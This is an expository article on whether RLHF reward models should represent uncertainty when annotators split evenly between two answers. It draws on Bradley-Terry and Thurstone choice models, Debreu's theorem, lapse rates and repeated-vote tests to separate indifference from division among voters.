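# Should reward models express uncertainty when people are split between two answers?

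## Comparisons, votes and reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to a prompt to predict how much people will like them. Companies that build chatbots train them on these scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is itself trained on a large number of comparisons, in each of which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People often pick different answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists as an open question whether such disagreement is noise or a signal.

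*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) compares two votes from the same dataset. In each, 22 people chose between two summaries of a post. They split 11 to 11 on a Reddit post about a road trip across the United States. One summary asks whether the writer should revisit childhood memories or go somewhere new, and the other asks for the best route and then poses the same choice. The vote was 22 to 0 on a post about dating a married man. The winning summary explains that the man has separated from his wife but still lives with her, and that no friend supports the relationship. The losing summary contains a puzzling sentence about what friends see when they look at the writer.

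The vote share of a pair is the fraction of people asked who prefer the first answer. It is 50% for the road trip and 0% for the married man. A pair is contested if the votes split nearly evenly, whatever the cause.

### How votes become a label

Both pairs come from an OpenAI project, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes in unusual detail. The team hired annotators through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and gave them paid training. Annotators first wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, before seeing the post. They then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions listed several qualities, from capturing the essence of the post down to brevity and style, and gave more weight to those at the top, but included no firm rule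 for trading one against another.

A pair rarely gets twenty-two votes. Most pairs in the project went to a single annotator, because the team wanted as many pairs as possible for its money. Only 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which the team used to check agreement. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On pairs with enough shared votes, taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

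That gain is the argument for recording only the majority label, a single winner, instead of several votes. If annotators sometimes make mistakes, and do so independently, the majority will be wrong less often than each annotator. But this assumes there is a right answer, and the researchers whose judgments served as the standard agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the pairs used to measure the gain.

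Majority voting is nonetheless the standard way to merge several labels, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It turns a vote of 12 to 10 and a vote of 22 to 0 into the same training example. A vote of 11 to 11 has no majority, so someone must pick a winner at random or drop the pair. Small panels hide this problem, because three annotators who must each pick an answer always produce a majority. If the wider population is evenly split on a pair, three independent annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time.

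Some teams use more elaborate rules. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 pairs of answers, each scored by three to five annotators. Annotators chose from six scores, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three scores closest to one another. If those lay more than two points apart, it discarded the pair; otherwise, it averaged them and rounded the result. The team published the pairs that rounded to zero but didn't train reward models on them.

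These rules reduce five scores of +2, +2, +2, −2 and −2 to three scores of +2, so a 3-to-2 vote enters training as a unanimous one. If the three remaining scores favor different answers, either they lie more than two points apart or they are all −1s and +1s, whose average rounds to zero. In both cases, the rules exclude the pair from the reward model's training data.

Older practice allowed for ties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The team recorded "equally good" as a label of one half for each clip and left out incomparable pairs. A training target like this, which can take any value between 0 and 1, is called a soft label. For a pair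 with several votes, it equals the vote share. Soft labels require the individual votes, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets preserve each annotator's label.

### From labels to scores, and from scores to a policy

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

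$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward margin. The predictions depend only on this margin, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. Solving the formula for the margin shows that a vote share of $p$ corresponds to a margin of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds.

| Vote share for A | Odds | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
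| 51% | 51 to 49 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

No finite margin corresponds to 100%, so a model that fitted the 22-to-0 vote perfectly would need scores infinitely far apart.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded winner. If all 22 votes on the road-trip pair enter the training set, eleven push the margin up and eleven push it down, so their total loss is lowest at a margin of zero. A soft label of one half has the same effect. With a single label, from a lone annotator or a coin toss, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows in the winner's favor, and only the labels on similar pairs keep the margin from growing further.

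Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to train the chatbot, which is called the policy at this stage because it amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. The penalty helps keep the policy from settling on one kind of answer or producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

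People cannot judge every new answer directly, because a policy in training produces far more than anyone could read. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a separate reward model lets the policy improve on material that nobody has labelled, and that developers can test the reward model on its own. However, the last stage, in which the policy is trained, uses the reward model's scores and no votes. If those scores don't reflect a division among voters, the policy's training cannot take it into account.

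RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, and says it mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people can differ about these qualities.

### Four ways to reach an even split

Annotators sometimes choose without regard to the options, because they misclick, are tired, or face an answer too long to read. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these lapses in their model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. At that rate, A would still get 95% of the vote on a pair where everyone prefers it. Lapses could turn such a clear preference into an even split only if almost everyone answered carelessly. That looks unlikely on the road-trip pair, since annotators in the same project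 voted 22 to 0 on the married-man pair.

A near-tie is a pair that most people find about equally good. When forced to choose, they go by a whim or some trivial feature, so the votes split. Gooding and Mansoor, who later trained reward models on pairs with different levels of agreement, explain the road-trip vote in roughly this way. They think agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the two texts, which is small here. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in language data, insists that such ties are not noise. When several annotators mark a tie, their shared indifference is a fact about the two answers.

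In a divided population, by contrast, groups of people hold clear and opposite preferences. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the splits they studied to differences between individuals rather than to errors. They give the example of a user who asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One answer is that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other starts to list methods. Few readers would call these two equally good. People can also be divided over something as mild as length. The road-trip totals could have come from eleven voters who firmly wanted the shorter summary and eleven who firmly wanted the one that mentions the route.

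Finally, a person may be unable to compare the options. Someone who sees that one summary is tighter and the other more complete may have no view on how much completeness to trade for brevity. This differs from finding them equal. If a person finds two answers exactly equal, a small improvement to one will make them prefer it, but a person who cannot weigh brevity against completeness may be just as unable to choose after the improvement as before. The 2017 clip-comparison experiment had a button for this, but when people are forced to choose, their answer is recorded as an ordinary vote.

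More than one of these causes can affect the same pair of answers, and vote totals do not separate them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average direction of preference. An even vote could come from pure noise, a lasting split between people, or ties and refusals that the forced choice hid.

The Bradley-Terry model gives an 11-to-11 vote a margin of zero whatever caused the split, but how well zero fits depends on the cause. If voters found the answers nearly equal, zero describes each voter well. If the population is divided, zero predicts the total well but describes every voter badly, since each has a large margin in one direction or the other. If lapses in attention caused the split, zero understates the preference that attentive readers would have shown. If voters could not compare the answers, zero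 implies that the answers are equal, which nobody judged them to be.

### Three things called uncertainty

Researchers who want reward models to express uncertainty mean different things by "uncertainty". *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, sorts existing work by what each method measures.

Some methods use the reward margin. A small margin means that each answer has a predicted probability near one half of being chosen by the next person. An ordinary reward model can express this kind of uncertainty without any change to its design, provided that its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match people's actual vote shares. Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar, writing that a reward model should ideally treat a divided pair as a tie or give the favoured answer a smaller advantage.

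Other methods have the model output a distribution of scores for each answer, commonly a mean and a variance. The spread of the distribution represents how much the answer's value varies between readers or occasions. If two answers have equal means, the model predicts a 50% chance that either is preferred, whether the spreads are narrow or wide. A distributional reward model can therefore, in principle, make the same prediction when readers are nearly indifferent and when they are sharply divided, and still distinguish the two cases by their spreads. When the means differ, the spread does affect the prediction. With normally distributed, independent scores whose means are 1 apart, a standard deviation of 0.5 on each answer gives the better one a 92% chance of being preferred, and a standard deviation of 2 gives it 64%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues,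 2026) criticizes the Bradley-Terry model because it has no spread to adjust and so can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin between the scores.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. In a reward model, it is how far the score might move if the model had more. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with the uncertainty in tossing a fair coin. The best forecast for heads is 50%, and more data cannot improve it. A person who has never seen the coin may also say 50%, but that person has something to learn about it. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same task, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and measure how far their scores diverge.

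The road-trip pair also has some of this uncertainty. With 22 votes split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the true vote share runs from about 31% to 69%, which corresponds to a margin of up to 0.8 in either direction. Another thousand votes would narrow that range a great deal. If the share then settled at 50%, the epistemic uncertainty about it would be nearly gone, but the predicted probability would still be 50%.

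Ignoring this distinction can waste money. Developers use uncertainty estimates to decide which pairs to send to annotators next, and *RewardUQ* cites work that uses a small margin as the sign of uncertainty. A team that selects pairs by margin alone can keep buying votes for pairs like the road trip after the vote share is well known. Meanwhile, it can put off collecting votes for a pair that annotators would decide 22 to 0, but that the model scores confidently and wrongly because it lacks data.

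## Theory: how choice frequencies measure utility differences

Psychologists used inconsistent choices as measurements long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1860 the German scientist Gustav Fechner published *Elemente der Psychophysik*, a book about measuring sensations. Because nobody can observe how heavy a weight feels to another person, Fechner built a scale by counting how often people misjudged which of two weights was heavier. Later psychologists and economists extended the method from weights to preferences. On their theory, an even split between two answers is a measurement that places them at the same point on a scale of value.

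### Scales built from mistakes

In Fechner's "method of right and wrong cases", an observer compares the same two weights many times and says each time which is heavier. The observer is nearly always right if the weights differ a lot, and divides the answers evenly if they are equal. In between, the proportion of right answers rises smoothly with the difference. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, write Fechner's assumption as

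$$P(b \text{ judged heavier than } a) = \Phi\big(h(a)\,(b-a)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the weights are equal. $h(a)$ is the observer's sensitivity near weight $a$. The larger it is, the steeper the curve and the smaller the difference the observer can reliably detect. Scientists already used the normal curve to describe measurement errors, and *Rediscovering the Past* says Fechner's theory of mental judgment was the first to apply it to how people tell stimuli apart.

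Fechner's data suggested that sensitivity falls in proportion to the weight, so that $h(a) = K/a$ for some constant $K$. A 10-gram difference on a 100-gram weight is then as easy to notice as a 100-gram difference on a kilogram. As Dzhafarov and Colonius reconstruct the method, the felt distance between two weights $a$ and $b$ is the sum of the sensitivities at all the weights between them. This sum is proportional to $\ln(b/a)$, so each doubling of the weight adds the same amount of felt heaviness. Dzhafarov and Colonius consider the summation, rather than the logarithm, Fechner's lasting idea. The summation depends on observers making mistakes. If an observer never confuses two weights, comparing them directly cannot reveal how far apart they feel, so the observer has to compare weights between them.

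Asking people directly what differences they could perceive worked less well. *The Psychophysics of Movement* (1892) discusses a method in which observers choose the smallest difference they think they can perceive. Those who chose the smallest differences tended to be the worst observers.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Some qualities, such as the excellence of handwriting, can't be measured in physical units like grams. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone showed how to measure them by comparison. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The average impression is the specimen's scale value, $S$, and the standard deviation is its dispersion, $\sigma$, which is large for a specimen that is hard to judge. Thurstone spaced the scale so that one observer's impressions of a specimen follow a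 normal distribution. In each comparison, the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment.

The difference between two normally distributed impressions is itself normal, with mean $S_1 - S_2$. This leads to Thurstone's law:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The number $x_{12}$ is the point on the standard normal curve below which the area equals the observed share of choices for specimen 1. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.25 for 60% and 1.64 for 95%. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference. It includes a correlation, $r$, because the two impressions may influence each other. The correlation is positive if, for example, an observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and negative if a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse by contrast.

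At 50%, $x_{12}$ is zero, so $S_1 = S_2$ in every version of the law, whatever the dispersions and the correlation. For any other share, the scale difference also depends on the square root term, which a single vote count can't determine. The equality is between averages, and the law applies most directly to one observer judging the same pair repeatedly. Thurstone thought it safe to extend the law to many observers judging once each, as long as "the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices".

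With many specimens, one can estimate some of the unknowns from the votes. If $r$ is the same for all pairs, five specimens give ten vote shares and nine unknowns, which is the smallest soluble case. The arithmetic was forbidding in 1927, so Thurstone offered simpler versions. The simplest, Case V, sets $r$ to zero and makes all dispersions equal. Measured in units of that common dispersion, the law becomes

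$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x_{12}$$

A share of 60% now always means a distance of 0.36, whichever specimens are compared, but this assumes that all specimens are equally hard to judge. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example with three specimens of unequal dispersion. Judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, yet the gap between C and B is one and a half times the gap between B and A. He warns against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test, and in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* he describes a criterion for deciding when the assumption is good enough.

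Case V caught on because it was convenient. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applied it to a group in which each person judged each pair once, much as annotators do now. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same assumption but uses a different curve.

### From random utility to Bradley-Terry

Economists call this kind of theory a random utility model. Each answer has a fixed value. Each time a person chooses, a random part is added to each value, and the person picks the answer with the higher total. The fixed values are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the random parts are $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, and the reward margin is $m = r_A - r_B$. A person picks A when $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ exceeds $r_B + \varepsilon_B$, that is, when $\varepsilon_B$ is less than $\varepsilon_A + m$.

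If the random parts are normal, this is Thurstone's model. The Bradley-Terry model follows if they are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. The probability that a standard Gumbel variable falls below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$, and its density at $x$ is $e^{-x}e^{-e^{-x}}$. To find the probability that A wins, fix A's random part at $x$, take the probability that B's random part falls below $x + m$, and add up over all $x$, weighting by the density:

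$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}e^{-e^{-x}}\,e^{-e^{-(x+m)}}\,dx$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns this into a simple integral:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-t(1+e^{-m})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. The choice between the logistic and normal distributions matters little for contested pairs. If the normal model is scaled so that the two curves have the same slope at 50%, a 60% share gives a margin of 0.41 under Bradley-Terry and 0.40 under the normal model. At 75% the margins are 1.10 and 1.08. At 99% they are 4.60 and 3.71, and the gap keeps widening as the share approaches 100%. The margin of a lopsided pair therefore depends heavily on how the tails of the random part are assumed to behave, and few datasets are suitable for checking that assumption. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based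 Reward Modeling*, attribute the logistic curve's popularity to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

*On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (Batley, 2007) explains that these models leave the zero and the unit of the scale open. Adding a constant to every value changes no choice probability, and neither does multiplying all the values and random parts by the same positive number. Bradley-Terry sets the unit by fixing the size of the random part. A margin of 1 then means that the gap between two answers is about 0.55 standard deviations of the random difference between them. If people chose less consistently on every comparison, all the margins would shrink, even though the answers would be no closer in quality.

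The random part can represent different things. Batley recounts that the economists who introduced the random utility model around 1960 meant it to describe one person facing the same choice repeatedly. Daniel McFadden later reinterpreted it as a model of many people choosing once, which suited the data economists had. Reward models use the same kind of data. In this case, Sun and colleagues explain, each answer has a true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the results determine the annotator's choice. The only randomness is in which annotator receives the pair. On this reading, the "noise" in the Bradley-Terry model is disagreement between people. But Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows if all annotators share the same scores and the comparison itself is random.

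### Debreu's theorem

A random utility model starts by assuming that answers have values. The economist Gérard Debreu asked the reverse question: what must choice probabilities look like for such values to exist? His answer appeared in 1958 in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, gives a modern statement. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ when the person must choose one, so that $P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1$. Debreu looked for a utility function $u$ such that

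$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d)$$

Whenever people choose $a$ over $b$ more often than $c$ over $d$, the difference in utility must be larger for the pair $a$ and $b$. Debreu proved that such a function exists if the probabilities meet two conditions:

- **Quadruple condition:** $P(a,b) \ge P(c,d)$ exactly when $P(a,c) \ge P(b,d)$.
- **Solvability:** if $P(a,b)$ is at least some probability $\pi$ (strictly between 0 and 1) and $P(a,c)$ is at most $\pi$, there is an option $e$ for which $P(a,e)$ is exactly $\pi$.

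The quadruple condition restates a fact of arithmetic in terms of probabilities. If $u(a)-u(b)$ is at least $u(c)-u(d)$, then rearranging gives that $u(a)-u(c)$ is at least $u(b)-u(d)$. Suppose that 75% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, and 60% prefer $c$ to $d$. The condition then implies that $a$ does at least as well against $c$ as $b$ does against $d$, which new votes could disprove. Solvability means that the set of options has no gaps. A utility function can exist without solvability, but the quadruple condition alone does not guarantee one.

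Strong stochastic transitivity, a more familiar condition, is too weak to guarantee a utility function of Debreu's kind. It requires that if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each at least half the time, then $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as $a$ beats $b$ and at least as often as $b$ beats $c$. Ryan constructs a case that meets both this condition and solvability but has no such utility function. In this case, no option ever gets more than 75% of the choices, however good it is. For example, $a$ might beat $b$ 55% of the time, while both are so much better than $c$ that each beats it 75% of the time. Under a utility function of Debreu's kind, $a$ would have more utility than $b$ and so would beat $c$ more often than $b$ does, but the ceiling makes the two rates equal.

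Debreu's theorem doesn't specify the curve that turns utility differences into probabilities. Bradley-Terry assumes the curve is logistic, so odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 9 to 2, or 82% of the time. The normal model also predicts 82%. But if A beats B and B beats C at 95% each, Bradley-Terry predicts that 28 people in 10,000 will prefer C to A, while the normal model predicts 5. Reward-model datasets are poorly suited to testing such predictions because, as Sun and colleagues point out, each answer usually appears in only one comparison.

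Even if the conditions hold, not everyone accepts that the resulting differences measure how much people prefer one thing to another. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes ordinalism, the dominant position in economics since the early twentieth century, which holds that choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. The economist R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that acts of choice cannot reveal strength of preference, so the only evidence for it is introspection or asking people. The philosopher Patrick Suppes disagreed, and treated choice frequencies as one of several ways to measure utility differences. But Baccelli and Mongin find it unclear whether even he took the differences obtained from frequencies to be strengths of preference.

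The dispute is over whether choosing something more often means liking it more. Ryan mentions evidence that people rarely pick an option that is transparently worse than the alternative. Someone offered $10.00 or $10.01 will take the extra cent nearly every time, and hardly care about it. A lopsided share can therefore come from a small difference that is easy to see, which is a serious problem for interpreting 95% as a large gap in value. It is less of a problem for interpreting an even split as a small gap, at least for one person, because somebody who pays attention and still picks each option half the time is unlikely to strongly prefer either.

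Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so a simple classifier could replace Bradley-Terry. That is correct if developers use the scores only to pick the best of several answers. But the sizes of the differences between scores matter in the training that Stiennon and colleagues describe. It subtracts a penalty from the score, so doubling every difference would change the balance between the score and the penalty.

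### How much a vote reveals

Suppose that $n$ people vote on a pair whose true vote share is $p$. The share they produce has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The margin is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which changes $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ times as fast as $p$ does. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the margin:

$$\text{SE}(m) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half, so a vote gives the most precise estimate of the margin when people are evenly split. However, finding out which answer leads is hardest when the split is even. The last column of the table gives roughly how many votes it takes for the expected lead to reach two standard errors, except at 95%, where the lead is too large for this approximation to work. Six votes are usually enough for that pair, because all six will agree about three times in four, while for an evenly split pair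 all six would agree only 3% of the time.

| True vote share | Reward margin | Standard error with 100 votes | Votes needed to show who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 | 12 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.46 | 6 |

When 51% of people prefer one of two answers, a hundred votes show that the margin is probably between −0.4 and 0.4. That is good evidence that the answers are close in utility, but almost no evidence about which is ahead. A small panel's majority vote is hardly better than a single vote at identifying the answer most people prefer, since a single voter sides with the true majority 51% of the time and a panel of three does so 51.5%.

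Thurstone noted that vote shares of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable, and derived weights for combining them. With equal numbers of votes, his formula gives the 55% result about nine times the weight of the 99% result. Under Bradley-Terry, the 55% result gets 25 times the weight.

This affects which pairs a team should pay people to label. With 10,000 votes, a team could find out which side leads on one 51% pair, or collect 100 votes on each of 100 pairs and learn the margins of the closer ones to within about 0.4. The second plan is nearly always better for training a reward model. Picking the wrong winner of a 51% pair does little harm, because 49% of people then get the answer they prefer instead of 51%. Each extra vote on the same pair also adds less precision than the last, since halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

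A reward model has to predict preferences on pairs nobody voted on, so the best pairs to label are those whose votes help it predict the others. In the simplest version, which Sun and colleagues trace to the 1970s, the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length or the number of facts it includes. If two answers differ only on one feature, by $d$, a vote on them carries information about that feature's weight in proportion to $p(1-p)\,d^2$. Two nearly identical answers will split the vote evenly, but $d$ is close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the votes. A pair is much more useful if the answers differ clearly in several ways and people still divide. If the road-trip voters found the shorter summary about as good as the one that mentions the route, their votes measure how much completeness they would give up for brevity. A rule that sends pairs to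 annotators only because the predicted margin is small would not distinguish the road-trip summaries from near-duplicates.

### Why the scale needs disagreement

Under Bradley-Terry, no finite margin best fits a unanimous vote, and such votes barely distinguish one large margin from another. The loss per vote is 0.049 at a margin of 3, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The 22-to-0 vote on the married-man pair puts the true share above about 85% with 95% confidence, which corresponds to a margin of at least 1.7. It sets no upper limit, whereas the even vote on the road trip limits the margin on both sides.

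If every pair in a dataset were unanimous and the votes were consistent with one ranking, the scale of the scores would be undetermined, because doubling any scores that put the answers in the right order would improve the fit. Doubling stops improving the fit only when some votes go against the model's prediction, because a larger margin between two scores increases the loss on those votes. On a pair that people split evenly, the average loss per vote is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.81 at a margin of 1 and 1.55 at a margin of 3.

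Exact ties alone cannot set the unit, because a difference of zero is zero at any scale. In practice they still limit how large the scores get, because a reward model always gives some tied pairs a nonzero margin, and scaling up the scores enlarges those errors. Pairs with an uneven split set the unit directly. With 100 votes, the standard error is 50% of the margin when one answer gets 60% of the votes and 21% when it gets 75%. It is lowest, at about 15%, when the share is near 92%, and then rises again as dissenting votes become rare.

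With contested pairs, a team can also measure gaps that are too large to measure directly. Suppose there are six answers, A to F, and 80% of people prefer each one to the next. Each step has odds of 4 to 1, or a margin of 1.39. If Bradley-Terry holds, A beats F at 1,024 to 1, a margin of 6.93. A team that used 500 votes to compare A with F directly would probably see no dissent, and learn only that the margin is large. If it used 100 votes on each of the five steps instead, it could estimate the total margin with a standard error of about 0.56. Fechner extended his scale from light weights to heavy ones in the same way, by adding up differences small enough that people sometimes got them wrong.

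When each pair gets a single vote, as most did in Stiennon and colleagues' project, the reward model can learn about disagreement only from votes on similar pairs. If annotators favour the shorter of two similar summaries in 60 cases out of 100, a model that cannot tell those cases apart fits the votes best with a margin of 0.41. But a model large enough to memorize each case can fit all 100 votes with huge margins. Developers prevent this by stopping training early or penalizing large scores, so the size of the margins depends partly on those decisions.

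### Lapses as a separate source of error

In all these models, errors become rarer as the gap between the options grows. Lapses do not follow this pattern, so the usual remedy is to model them separately. Suppose that a fraction $e$ of choices ignore the options and fall on either side with equal probability. The vote share is then

$$P(A \succ B) = (1-e)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} + \frac{e}{2}$$

where the $e$ in the exponent is the usual mathematical constant. If the margin is zero, the share is one half at any lapse rate. If the margin is very large, the share approaches $1 - e/2$ and never gets higher. Solving for the margin shows how much the lapse rate changes the reading of a vote:

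| Vote share | Margin with no lapses | Margin with 2% lapses | Margin with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 2.92 | 4.49 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 4.57 | none fits |

If the assumed lapse rate is wrong, the estimated utility differences will still be roughly right for contested pairs but could be far off for lopsided ones. In a model with a 10% lapse rate, the true share choosing either answer cannot exceed 95%, so any higher observed share has to be attributed to chance.

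In their 2017 experiment with video clips, Christiano and colleagues fixed the lapse rate at 10% instead of estimating it. This limits how much one bad label can affect training. Without the correction, a vote against a margin of 10 adds a loss of about 10, and the loss keeps growing with the margin. With it, the loss from one vote can never exceed 3.0, so a single misclick does little to shrink a large margin.

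Only clear pairs can be used to estimate the lapse rate, because lapses do not change the share of an evenly split pair. A team could include some pairs with an obvious winner and measure the share of wrong answers, which should be half the lapse rate. One pair with 22 votes is too little data for a good estimate. If the married-man pair was obvious to everyone who paid attention, a 22-to-0 result had a 32% chance of occurring at a lapse rate of 10%, and a 3% chance at 30%. Lapses could have hidden an obvious winner on the road-trip pair only if the lapse rate was about 62%, even at the top of that vote's confidence interval.

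When Fechner's method allowed observers to answer "equal", the experimenter divided those answers between the two sides by some rule. Christiano and colleagues did the same in their 2017 experiment, dividing "equally good" answers evenly. Those answers therefore counted as evidence that two clips were close in utility, while the lapse rate only reduced the weight of ordinary choices on pairs where one clip was clearly better.

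## Theory: what a vote share cannot reveal

Random utility models begin with choice probabilities, which nobody can observe directly. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce remarked that researchers estimate them either by asking many people once each and treating the people as alike, or by asking one person many times and treating the occasions as alike. He thought both assumptions often fail. People's tastes differ, and someone asked the same question twice may remember their first answer or have changed their mind.

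Annotation projects normally make the first assumption. More voters on the road-trip summaries would give a more precise estimate of the vote share, but would not show whether the voters were alike.

### Two populations with the same vote share

Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between answers A and B. In a second population, half the people have a margin of 3 in favor of A, and the other half have the same margin in favor of B. Each person votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so someone with a margin of 3 picks their favorite 95% of the time. The votes split evenly in both populations, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both a margin of zero.

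Now an editor fixes a clumsy sentence in A, which raises A's value by 0.5 for every reader. In the indifferent population, all margins rise to 0.5, and A's share rises to 62%. In the divided population, the margins become 3.5 and −2.5. A's supporters now choose it 97% of the time instead of 95%, and its opponents 8% instead of 5%, so A's overall share is only 52%.

| Value of the improvement to each person | A's share, indifferent population | A's share, divided population | Bradley-Terry margin for the divided population |
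|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 52% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 1.09 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 2.76 |

Measured by the fitted margin, the edit is worth 0.09 in the divided population, less than a fifth of what it is worth to each reader. A reward model trained on such votes would give clumsy sentences too little weight, because these readers care about them as much as readers in the other population do but have stronger reasons for voting as they do.

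A small improvement $\delta$ raises a person's probability of choosing A by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is that person's own probability. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an indifferent person and 0.045 for someone with a margin of 3 in either direction. How much an improvement changes the vote share therefore depends on how many people are close to indifference, which the original vote share doesn't show. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) state the general point for any yes-or-no choice in *Time is Knowledge*. If each choice depends on whether a hidden quantity is above or below zero, the vote share shows only how much of that quantity's distribution lies on each side of zero.

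A team could use the edit as a test. With 400 votes, a share near one half has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the ten-point gap between 52% and 62% would be easy to see. With 22 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, larger than the gap.

### Asking the same people again

Showing the original pair to the same people twice takes less work. An indifferent person repeats their answer 50% of the time, and a person with a margin of 3 repeats it 91% of the time. Twenty people would usually be enough to tell these rates apart.

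Saravanan and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They code votes as +1 and −1, take each person's average vote over imagined repetitions, and measure persistent disagreement as the variance of those averages across people. It is 0 if everyone wavers equally and 1 if half the population always votes one way and half always the other. It can be calculated from two observable rates, as twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier vote. In the example, different people disagree half the time in both populations. In the indifferent population, people also contradict themselves half the time, so persistent disagreement is 0. In the divided population, they contradict themselves 9% of the time, so persistent disagreement is 0.82.

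The theorem assumes that, given a person's tastes, their second vote is independent of their first. If people remembered their first vote and repeated it to seem consistent, a near-tie would look like a lasting division.

Repeated votes do not show how many people had no preference and voted only because they had to. Measuring that share requires an option to abstain. The closer the vote, the harder it is to tell why people split. Saravanan and colleagues show that at an even split, persistent disagreement and the share of people without a preference can take any values from 0 to 1 that add up to no more than 1. The range narrows as the vote becomes more lopsided, and both must be 0 when the vote is unanimous.

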